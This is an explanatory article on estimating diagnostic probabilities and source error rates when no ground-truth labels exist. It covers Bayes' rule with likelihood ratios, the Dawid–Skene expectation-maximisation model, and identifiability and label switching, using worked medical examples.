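# Confidence bounds for AI diagnoses that combine unreliable sources without ground-truth labels

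## How sources of unequal accuracy are combined into one probability

A diagnosis usually rests on several *sources*, meaning any inputs that bear on it, such as a home blood test, a symptom questionnaire, or a chest X-ray read by software. Any of them can be wrong about the *true state*, which is whether the patient actually has the condition. If a procedure can establish the true state with certainty, its result is a *ground-truth label*, and researchers can measure a source's accuracy by counting how often it matches the label. Often no such procedure exists. In that case, statisticians mainly use latent class models, which infer each source's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the sources, then give each patient a probability of disease with a range of uncertainty. These models use a small calculation to combine conflicting results into one probability. The calculation is easiest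 to follow when the accuracy of each source is already known.

The cheap sources make many errors, and their error rates are often uncertain. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Network for Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources in Medical Diagnoses* (Donnat, Kreindler and colleagues, 2020), which combines home antibody tests for COVID-19 with symptom questionnaires, reports that the tests' detection rate can be as low as 70% in people without symptoms. *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023* (Hillier, Deeks and colleagues, 2025) found that poor study design and reporting made the evidence on home kits in general hard to judge. According to BBC News' *Health DIY tests often inaccurate, study says*, some kits were claimed to be more than 98% accurate, but manufacturers often had not published the data behind such claims.

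AI readers of chest X-rays have a better record. Three products tested in sub-Saharan Africa detect 86–91% of tuberculosis cases, according to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, although other conditions can also cause an abnormal X-ray.

Checking any of this against the truth can be hard. Latent tuberculosis infection has no certain test, and researchers evaluate new malaria tests against a microscopist whose own accuracy is usually unknown (*Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*). Even biopsy and autopsy can err (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016, *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*). In other cases a good confirmatory test exists but is given to only some people. In the Ugandan screening study behind *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, staff asked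 for a sputum sample only from people whose X-ray scored above 0.1 on the software's scale of 0 to 1, so the true state of everyone below that score was unconfirmed.

### Three sources and one patient

The *sensitivity* of a yes/no source is the probability that it is positive when the disease is present, and its *specificity* is the probability that it is negative when the disease is absent. *Prevalence* is the share of the population that has the disease.

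Suppose, for illustration, that prevalence is 20% and that three sources are available:

- a home test with sensitivity 70% and specificity 95%
- a symptom with sensitivity 60% and specificity 70%
- an AI image reader with sensitivity 85% and specificity 80%

A patient has the symptom, a negative home test and a positive AI reading. Two of these sources point towards disease and one points away from it.

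Of every 1,000 people in this population, 200 have the disease. The home test misses 30% of them, or 60 people. Of those 60, 36 (60%) have the symptom, and the AI reader flags 85% of the 36, or about 31. Of the 800 people without the disease, 760 test negative, 228 of those have the symptom, and the AI reader wrongly flags 20% of the 228, or about 46. So about 76 people in 1,000 have this combination of results, and about 31 of them are ill, which makes the patient's probability of disease about 40%.

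Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the headcount, and it is tidiest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. These are the *prior* odds, which describe the patient before any result comes in. Each result then multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable that result is with the disease than without it. For a positive result the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative one it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. What comes out is the *posterior* odds, which take the results into account:

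posterior odds = prior odds × LR(test) × LR(symptom) × LR(AI reader)

0.25 × 0.316 × 2 × 4.25 = 0.67

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.67 / 1.67 is about 0.40.

The combined probability depends on the prior as much as on any source. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates this with prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer, at a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by about 10.3 for any patient. In an 80-year-old man with an assumed prior of 80%, this raises the probability of cancer to about 98%. In a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result raises it only to just under 5%.

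### What lets the ratios multiply

One step in the headcount needs defending. It took the 60 ill people whom the home test had missed and assumed that 60% of them would have the symptom, the same share as among ill people generally. It made the same kind of assumption about the AI reader. The name for this is *conditional independence*: once the true state is fixed, one source's error says nothing about another's. In symbols, for two results A and B,

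P(A and B | true state) = P(A | true state) × P(B | true state)

Conditional independence allows the sources to be related, as long as the disease accounts for the whole relationship. In the example, the home test is positive for 18% of the population and the AI reader for 33%. If the two were unrelated, both would be positive for about 6% of people. The real figure is 12.7%, because both respond to the same disease. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) also stresses the distinction between unrelated and conditionally independent sources. It shows that when the condition holds, it is enough to know how each source relates to the disease separately, so nobody has to measure all the sources together in the same patients.

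Assuming that the sources' results are independent among the ill and among the healthy greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Without this assumption, three yes/no sources need seven probabilities for each group, one for every combination of results except the last, which follows because the probabilities sum to 1. A questionnaire with 14 symptoms needs 16,383 probabilities per group without the assumption and 14 with it.

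### Weights on a log scale

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus one term for each source, and that term is the log of the source's likelihood ratio. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this quantity the name *weight of evidence*, as *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* records. In base 10 the three sources look like this:

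| Source | Ratio if positive | Ratio if negative | Weight if positive | Weight if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home test | 14 | 0.316 | +1.15 | −0.50 |
| Symptom | 2 | 0.571 | +0.30 | −0.24 |
| AI reader | 4.25 | 0.188 | +0.63 | −0.73 |

The prior contributes −0.60, so the sum for the example patient is −0.60 − 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.63 = −0.17, which again corresponds to odds of 0.67.

A source therefore has two weights, one for each result, and they can differ a lot. The home test is the strongest source when it is positive, because it rarely gives a false alarm. When it is negative, it counts for less than a negative AI reading, because it misses three cases in ten. For this reason, ranking the sources once from best to worst and using that ranking whatever the results leads to errors, as does a majority vote. When exactly two of the three sources are positive, the probability is 40% if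 the negative one is the home test, 57% if it is the AI reader, and 89% if it is the symptom.

A source gets a weight of zero when its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because its result is then equally probable with and without the disease. Symptoms can deserve a weight close to zero. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,890 chest X-rays; 91.5% of the participants reported at least one tuberculosis symptom, and 15.3% of the images counted as TB-positive. If 15.3% of the participants had tuberculosis, then even if all of them had a symptom, about 90% of the others must have had one too. The likelihood ratio for having a symptom was therefore at most 1.11, so reporting one barely changed the probability of tuberculosis in that group.

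Clinicians use these sums directly in some scoring systems. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* builds a triage score for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It gives each symptom points based on the natural log of its likelihood ratio, then adds up the points. It first adjusts the ratios by logistic regression, which lowers the points for symptoms that overlap. That adjustment needs patients whose true state is known, and the study used a laboratory test, GeneXpert, as the reference.

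### Sources that give a number

Some sources return a measurement instead of a yes or no. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the log of each measurement's likelihood is minus its squared error divided by twice its variance, and these terms add up just as the log ratios did. Mohammad-Djafari's *Probabilistic methods for data fusion* covers this case for two data sets on the same unknown quantity. The best estimate minimises the sum of the squared misfits, each divided by its variance, plus a term for the prior. With two direct readings and no prior information, the best estimate is the average of the readings, each weighted by one over its variance.

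Suppose a good thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees reads 38.0, and a poor one with a standard deviation of 0.6 reads 38.9. Weighting each reading by one over its variance, 25 for the first and about 2.8 for the second, gives the good thermometer 90% of the weight and a combined estimate of 38.09. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.19, slightly lower than the good thermometer's alone. It depends only on the two stated error sizes, so it would still be 0.19 if the readings were three degrees apart, even though a gap that large would be reason to suspect that one thermometer was broken.

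The same rule carries over when the measurement bears on a yes/no true state. Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed with one mean in ill people and a lower one in healthy people, and the same variance in both. The log of the likelihood ratio is then

(difference between the means) × (reading − midpoint between the means) / variance

A reading at the midpoint has no weight, and a reading's weight increases with its distance from the midpoint. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the weight of any given reading.

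Many yes/no sources, including the AI reader, are numerical scores converted to yes or no at a threshold. This loses information, because a score barely above the threshold gets the same weight as one far above it. The threshold also sets the error rates. Habibzadeh explains that where higher values indicate disease, raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. A figure such as "85% sensitive" therefore describes a reader at one particular threshold.

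### What the calculation takes for granted

The 40% is exact if its assumptions hold. There are four of them, and the number moves a good deal when one fails.

The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. A second AI reader that always agrees with the first adds no information, but the formula multiplies the odds by 4.25 a second time, and the patient's probability rises from 40% to 74%.

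The calculation assumes that no source is missing. If the patient never had an X-ray, leaving out its factor gives a probability of 14%, which is correct only if the absence of the X-ray carries no further information about the true state. It may well carry some if doctors order X-rays for the patients who worry them.

The method assigns each source the same accuracy for every patient. If the home test catches 90% of cases in people like this patient, rather than 70%, its negative result should count for much more, and the probability drops to 18%. Variation of this kind is common. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, the performance of AI X-ray readers differs by product, population and imaging conditions. Habibzadeh cites an umbrella review of 416 studies in which specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose.

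**The error rates are already known.** Early diagnostic software mostly took them from test manufacturers, medical research or earlier machine-learning studies. Much of this software used *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows join diseases to their findings and each arrow carries a probability. Donnat and colleagues list networks for conditions such as pyloric stenosis (a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in infants) and appendicitis, as well as one from 1994 that combined clinical data, laboratory results and imaging to diagnose gallbladder disease.

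Other networks relied on expert judgement, and the most ambitious of these covered much of internal medicine. Shwe and Cooper (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, describe a version with 534 diseases and 4,040 findings. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) estimates that the knowledge base behind it took about 25 person-years of work. Its compilers had graded, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each disease produces each finding, and one of the system's main developers translated the grades into probabilities of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. The priors came from the records of about 192,000 hospital patients. In one difficult case, the patient was known to have secondary pulmonary hypertension, but the network gave that diagnosis a probability of 0.00066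 and gave primary pulmonary hypertension 0.99.

Rough numbers may matter less than this suggests, at least on average. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, added heavy random noise to the probabilities in networks for liver and bile disease, and the average probability given to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. (Both this paper and Shwe and Cooper's date from the 1990s and went online in 2013.) But they generated their test patients from the network itself, and their score is an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel. In their own example, when the right answer is 70%, a system that always answers 70% scores the same as one that answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half. The two systems can give an individual patient very different answers, and a bound on one patient's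 diagnosis has to be right about that patient.

Borrowed rates are not always available. Donnat and colleagues list cases where they are missing, including the symptoms of a new disease, a test whose sensitivity nobody has established, and an algorithm that nobody has fully tested outside curated research data. Measuring the rates against another available test introduces its own error, which Subtil and colleagues give a formula for calculating. In the running example, if researchers treat the home test as the truth and score the AI reader against it, they will estimate the reader's sensitivity at 71% and its specificity at 75%, when the real figures are 85% and 80%, because they count some of its correct readings as mistakes. Using those estimates lowers the patient's probability from 40% to 31%. If there are no labels and no source is accurate enough to replace them, the only evidence left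 about each source's accuracy is how often it agrees with the others.

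## Learning each source's error rates without labels: expectation-maximisation

Two sources agree on a patient when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate depends on how accurate each one is. But we can infer little about accuracy from a single pair. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two people who are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time, and that two people who are always wrong will always agree. With a third source, we can compare agreement rates between pairs. If one source agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other, it is probably the most accurate of the three.

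Suppose that three sources are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of patients, ill and healthy alike, and that their errors are conditionally independent. The first and second then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Someone who sees only these three agreement rates can work backwards. Let a source's edge, *e*, be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that the edges here are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two edges:

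e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32, e₂e₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so the first edge is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first source is either right or wrong 90% of the time. Both are possible because three sources that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree exactly as often as three that were right at those rates. To choose 0.8, the analyst has to assume that most sources do better than guessing.

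This arithmetic rarely works for real sources. Most have different sensitivity and specificity, some report more than two categories, and agreement rates from a few hundred patients are noisy enough that the equations may have no exact solution. The usual approach is to look for the error rates that make the observed results most probable.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out the latent class model that most later work starts from. Their aim was to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without knowing the true answers. According to *data coding models*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, the same model works for diagnostic tests, with tests in place of doctors.

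Each patient *i* has a hidden class, which for a yes/no diagnosis is whether the patient has the condition. The number π(k) is the share of patients in class *k*. Each source *j* has a table of error rates, in which θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the source reports *l* when the patient's true class is *k*. For a yes/no source, the table has two rows, with the sensitivity and specificity on its diagonal.

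If a patient's class were known to be *k*, the probability of that patient's results would be π(k) multiplied by the matching entry from each source's table. This multiplication assumes conditional independence, as before. Since the class is hidden, the model adds up this product over all the classes, then multiplies the sums across patients to get the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole dataset:

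L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is what source *j* reported about patient *i*.

The classes and the error rates are both unknown, but each can be estimated from the other. To find the π and θ that maximise L, *expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a rough guess at the classes, then alternates between estimating the error rates by counting and estimating the classes with Bayes' rule.

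The *E-step* takes the current error rates as correct and works out each patient's class probabilities, μᵢ(k), exactly as in the previous section:

μᵢ(k) = π(k) × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the sum of the same product over all classes

The *M-step* takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the error rates by counting, except that each patient counts fractionally towards each class:

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of μᵢ(k) over the patients that source j reported as l) / (sum of μᵢ(k) over all patients)

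The new π(k) is the average of μᵢ(k) over all patients, so a patient with a 70% probability of disease adds 0.7 to the count of ill patients and 0.3 to the count of healthy ones.

### One round by hand

In the table below, three yes/no sources have each tested eight patients. Source A agrees with B on five patients and with C on five, and B and C agree on four. The starting guess for each patient is the vote share, the fraction of sources that were positive.

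| Patient | A | B | C | Vote share | After round 1 | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | + | + | − | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | + | − | + | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| 4 | + | − | − | 33% | 34% | 51% |
| 5 | − | + | − | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| 6 | − | − | + | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| 7 | − | − | − | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 | − | − | − | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The vote shares serve as the starting guess, so the first round begins with the M-step. They add up to 10/3, the expected number of ill patients. Source A was positive for patients 1 to 4, whose shares add up to 8/3, so its sensitivity is (8/3) / (10/3) = 80%. The expected number of healthy patients is 14/3. Source A was negative for patients 5 to 8, who contribute 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 = 10/3 to that total, so its specificity is (10/3) / (14/3) = 71%. The same calculation gives B and C a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity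 of 79% each. Prevalence is (10/3) / 8 = 42%, which makes the prior odds 0.71.

The E-step turns these rates into likelihood ratios. A positive result from any of the three sources multiplies the odds of disease by 2.8. A negative result multiplies them by 0.28 if it comes from A and by 0.51 if it comes from B or C. Patient 4's odds are 0.71 × 2.8 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.52, a probability of 34%. Patient 5's are 0.71 × 0.28 × 2.8 × 0.51 = 0.29, or 22%. The two patients had the same vote share, but their probabilities now differ because a negative result from A lowers the odds more than one from B or C.

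The second M-step uses the new probabilities, and A improves again:

| Source | Sensitivity, round 1 | Specificity, round 1 | Sensitivity, round 2 | Specificity, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 71% | 84% | 74% |
| B | 60% | 79% | 58% | 77% |
| C | 60% | 79% | 58% | 77% |

A source's positive likelihood ratio divided by its negative one is the factor by which the odds of illness differ between a positive and a negative result. Between the two rounds, this factor rises from 10 to 14 for A and falls from 5.5 to 4.4 for B and C. By round 6, patient 4 is more likely ill than healthy, although two of the three sources give a negative result.

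### Slow progress and local maxima

Patient 4's probability after each of the first six rounds is 34%, 41%, 45%, 47%, 49.5% and 51%. The gains shrink because every M-step works from probabilities that still partly reflect the starting guess. Dawid and Skene describe EM in their abstract as a "slow but sure" way to reach its estimates. In this example the estimates move slowly towards a sensitivity and specificity of 100% for A, which would make A's result the diagnosis. Those values maximise the likelihood, but eight patients are too few to justify believing that A makes no errors.

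Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, note that the likelihood rises with every round, but EM is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby points but may not be the highest possible. The data on the eight patients have a local maximum that is not the highest. EM reaches it by starting from B's results as the truth, instead of the vote shares. The first M-step then gives B a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, the E-step returns B's own results as the diagnoses, and further rounds change nothing. The dataset is about 22% less probable at this point than at the solution that favours A.

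For this reason the usual advice is to run EM from several starting points and keep the run with the highest likelihood. The common first choice is vote shares, which Raykar and colleagues also use. This choice is sensible because it starts EM from the assumption that most sources do better than guessing, whereas random starts can end at the mirror-image solution, in which "ill" and "healthy" are swapped. Another option is stochastic EM, which draws each patient's class at random from its current probabilities.

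### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene's example covers 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and graded the patient's health on a scale from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist read every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades. All seven grades match for only 16 patients.

The 1979 EM fit put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, five in class 3 and three in class 4. The dataset is small enough that the fit can be reproduced on any computer, and open-source implementations of the algorithm often include it as a test case.

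Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the same data by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior for the error rates and average over all plausible values of them. Their estimates for the first anaesthetist show what an error table looks like:

| True class | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Graded 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
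| 1 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 85% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 79% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 9% | 13% | 69% |

The anaesthetists' mistakes were typically off by one grade. The refit left almost no doubt about the classes of 40 of the 45 patients, and its classes match the 1979 ones for 41. The four exceptions are all among the five patients whose classes were least certain in the refit. The oddest is patient 2, who received five grades of 3 and two of 4. The 1979 fit put this patient in class 4, but the refit gives class 3 a probability of 98%.

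The likely reason is that class 4 is so small. With three patients in it, every anaesthetist's error rates for class 4 come from three cases, and such a row of the table can bend to fit almost anything. Pullin and colleagues give a related reason for avoiding plain EM, which is that it often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their prior prevents this by acting roughly like eight imaginary earlier grades per class for each anaesthetist, with 60% of them correct. (Fits that stop at a single best set of error rates also tend to give overconfident probabilities for the patients, a problem for a later section.)

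Another weakness of both the example and the refit is that they treat the first anaesthetist's three readings as if three separate people had made them. This matters for patient 12, whom the first anaesthetist graded 2 all three times. The other four anaesthetists gave grades of 3, 3, 4 and 3, yet the refit gives class 2 a probability of 87%. If the first anaesthetist's grade counted once and the refit's average error rates stayed the same, class 3 would be more probable than class 2.

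Repeated readings by an AI model raise the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to classify the same items several times and found strong correlation among the repeats for every model and prompt it examined. A latent class model that ignored this correlation produced biased, overconfident estimates. The paper proposes adding one parameter for how closely the repeats resemble each other.

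### When weak sources agree with each other

When the error rates are accurate, the combined probability can correctly go against the majority, as it did for the example patient in the previous section. But EM has to estimate the error rates first, and a majority of weak sources can mislead it. In a new example with eight patients, patients 1 to 4 are ill and 5 to 8 are healthy. Source A gets all eight right, while B and C both miss patient 4 and wrongly flag patient 5. The vote shares give starting probabilities of disease of 33% for patient 4 and 67% for patient 5. The first M-step then estimates sensitivity and specificity at 83% for A and 92% for B and C. The first E-step moves the probability of disease to 4% for patient 4, who is ill, and 96% for patient 5, who is healthy. After further rounds, EM converges to estimates of 100% accuracy for B and C and 75% for A.

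Running EM from more starting points does not help here, because the data are about 90 times as probable under this wrong answer as under the right one. Perfect sources would explain why B and C always agree, whereas two independent sources that are each 75% accurate would hardly ever agree on all eight results. More patients of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look stronger. The error comes from assuming conditional independence, and EM cannot test that assumption.

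How EM compares with a plain majority vote depends heavily on how the sources err. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who made errors independently, and the Dawid–Skene model recovered the true labels more often than majority vote by six to seven percentage points. The gap shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity can correct for this imbalance, but a majority vote cannot.

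EM's advantage over majority vote can vanish on real AI output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the verdicts of nine language models on four datasets. On one of them, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid–Skene EM was right 70.7% of the time and majority vote 72.0%. The paper's explanation is that EM can misjudge error rates when the judges' mistakes are highly correlated. EM can also fail when many sources are usually wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators are adversarial, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

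### Training a classifier at the same time

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the sources' reports, but a patient's age, medical history and any images can also help determine the true state. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues extended EM to use this information. They wanted to train software to recognise cancer when the only labels came from radiologists who disagreed, since a certain answer required a biopsy.

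They replaced the single prevalence with a separate prior for each patient, pᵢ, which a classifier computes from the patient's features. The E-step is otherwise the same. If aᵢ is the probability of the radiologists' labels given cancer and bᵢ their probability given no cancer, then

μᵢ = aᵢpᵢ / (aᵢpᵢ + bᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The M-step re-estimates each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity from weighted counts, then retrains the classifier using the probabilities μᵢ as labels. The paper uses logistic regression, but any classifier that can learn from probabilistic labels will work. Better labels improve the classifier, which in turn helps identify radiologists whose labels do not fit the images.

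The main test used 2,115 suspicious regions from mammograms, 497 of them cancerous according to biopsy. It simulated five radiologists, two experts and three novices, with sensitivities from 55% to 90%. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer ranks above a randomly chosen benign region.

| Test | Radiologists | Quantity scored | EM | Majority vote |
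|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 2 experts, 3 novices (simulated) | Classifier | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Mammograms | 2 experts, 3 novices (simulated) | Recovered labels | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| Mammograms | 1 expert, 7 novices (simulated) | Recovered labels | 0.967 | 0.872 |
| Breast MRI | 4 real radiologists | Classifier | 0.879 | 0.828 |
| Breast MRI | 4 real radiologists | Recovered labels | 0.944 | 0.937 |

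A classifier trained on the biopsy results scored 0.915 on the mammograms, so using labels from the five noisy radiologists instead reduced performance very little. Estimating the labels and training the classifier jointly also worked better than estimating the labels first and training afterwards, with classifier scores of 0.905 and 0.884 respectively.

In the most striking result, one expert stood out among seven novices because the simulation drew each novice's errors independently, so the novices rarely made the same mistake on the same image. This is why the result differs from the example of B and C, in which two weak sources were enough to beat a good one. Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true in general", since nearly everyone spots an advanced cancer, and they add that some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. The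 breast MRI test, the only one here with real radiologists, had just 75 lesions. Its recovered labels were barely better than majority vote, though the classifier gained about as much as in the simulations or slightly more.

### Methods from 2026

Some recent methods keep the 1979 model and adjust it for AI sources. *BayesPath* (2026) applies it to an AI model that identifies tissue from several views of each microscope slide. Each view produces one vote. As in Raykar and colleagues' method, each slide has its own prior instead of a shared class frequency. The votes enter the formula as shares that add up to 1, so all the votes on a slide together carry the weight of one. With this weighting, the first anaesthetist's three grades would not have decided the result for patient 12. Without labels, EM recovered the AI model's main confusions, such as reading heart tissue as muscle.

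Pretrained aggregators can be applied to a new dataset without fitting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, trained a neural network called CrowdFM on a very large collection of simulated crowds with known true answers. The network learns how patterns of agreement generally relate to the truth. On 22 real crowdsourcing benchmarks, it matched or beat methods fitted to each dataset separately.

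CrowdFM doesn't run EM, so it needs no starting point and can't get stuck in a local maximum. But its assumptions are built into the simulator, so its accuracy is limited by how closely the simulated crowds resemble the real one. Crowdsourcing data, in which many people label many items, also look quite different from data from a clinic with three or four tests. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that CrowdFM's probabilities are overconfident, like those of the Dawid–Skene model.

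Two other methods address weak sources that agree with one another. Zhu's *DGN* builds a graph that links annotators by how often they disagree, and estimates each annotator's reliability from their position in it, without EM. It targets annotators who corrupt the majority while agreeing closely with one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between AI judges. It argues that judges with overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts will share failures in ways that a simple grouping into families does not capture.

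## How many sources are needed before the data can settle their accuracy

EM returns error rates for any number of sources, even when the data cannot determine them. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem with 93 specimens from infected foot wounds. When a latent class model was fitted to two tests, culture and PCR (which detects a germ's genetic material), the estimates changed with the starting values, although the fit to the data stayed practically the same. The paper therefore interprets only a model with a third test, Gram stain, in which a technician stains the sample and examines it under a microscope.

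A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, calls a model non-identifiable when several sets of parameter values produce the same distribution of observable data. If two sets of error rates predict the same results, data from more patients cannot distinguish between them.

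### Counting frequencies and unknowns

With *m* yes/no sources, there are 2^m possible patterns of results, and the data are the frequencies of these patterns. These frequencies sum to 1, so only 2^m − 1 of them are independent. The 2m + 1 unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each source, plus the prevalence. The last column of the table adds two parameters for every pair of sources, one for shared errors among ill patients and one for shared errors among healthy patients.

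| Sources | Informative frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, every pair shares errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

Two sources give only three frequencies for estimating five unknowns, so the wound study's first model could not determine the sources' accuracy from the data alone. Three sources give exactly as many frequencies as unknowns if their errors are independent.

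One source can also be enough if it reads every patient three times. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* calls this a "Rule of Three". The number of positive readings per patient runs from 0 to 3, which gives three informative frequencies for three unknowns, the source's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence. But the errors have to be independent across readings, and those in the language models' repeated answers in the previous section were not.

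Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns is necessary, but it does not guarantee that the data can settle the sources' accuracy. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, describe the belief that it does as common, although the statistician Leo Goodman had already refuted it in 1974. For example, if one of three sources is a coin flip, there are still seven frequencies for seven unknowns. But the coin carries no information about the disease, so the data can't settle the accuracy of the other two sources any better than if the coin were left out.

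### Solving for three sources

For three independent sources, the error rates can be calculated algebraically from the observed frequencies of their answers. Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the formulas in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* because they thought the usual fitting procedure didn't show practitioners where the estimates came from.

Let J be a source's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. This is Youden's index, and it is 0 for a source that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. It is also the gap between the source's positive rate among the ill and its positive rate among the healthy. Let D be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, let X₁ be 1 or 0 for a positive or negative result from source 1, and let p₁ be that source's overall positive rate. Then

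X₁ − p₁ = J₁ × (D − π) + error

where π is the prevalence and the error averages zero among the ill and among the healthy.

To get the *covariance* of two sources, multiply their deviations X − p for each patient and average the products over all patients. If the sources err independently, every term containing an error averages out. The only thing left is J₁J₂ times the average of (D − π)², which is π(1 − π). So

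C₁₂ = π(1 − π) J₁J₂

Multiplying three deviations together gives the *third central moment* in the same way:

T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J₁J₂J₃

In the running example, prevalence is 20%, and J is 0.65 for both the home test and the AI reader and 0.30 for the symptom. The covariance between the home test and the AI reader is 0.0676, and the symptom has a covariance of 0.0312 with each of them. T is 0.01217. Anyone with data on enough patients could calculate the three covariances and T without knowing who was ill.

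To recover the prevalence, square T and divide by the product of the three covariances. All the J terms cancel:

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)) = 1 / (π(1 − π)) − 4

The left side is 2.25, so π(1 − π) = 1/6.25 = 0.16, and π is either 0.2 or 0.8. Pepe and Janes found it intriguing that the sources' positive rates do not affect this estimate. One explanation is that T measures how uneven the split between ill and healthy is, so it is zero when half the population is ill, whichever sources are used.

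The accuracies come next. For the home test,

J₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / (C₂₃ × π(1 − π)) = 0.4225

so J₁ is 0.65 or −0.65. This is the same step that gave the edges in the previous section. With J₁ = 0.65 and π = 0.2, the sensitivity is p₁ + (1 − π)J₁ = 0.18 + 0.52 = 70% and the false-positive rate is p₁ − πJ₁ = 0.18 − 0.13 = 5%, as they should be.

### Two answers that fit equally well

The second solution, with a prevalence of 80% and a negative J for every source, fits the data exactly as well as the first:

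| | First solution | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 80% |
| Home test, sensitivity / specificity | 70% / 95% | 5% / 30% |
| Symptom, sensitivity / specificity | 60% / 70% | 30% / 40% |
| AI reader, sensitivity / specificity | 85% / 80% | 20% / 15% |

The two solutions divide the patients into the same two groups but label opposite groups as ill, so each source's sensitivity in one solution is its false-positive rate in the other. Statisticians call this *label swapping* or *label switching*, and it happens with any number of sources.

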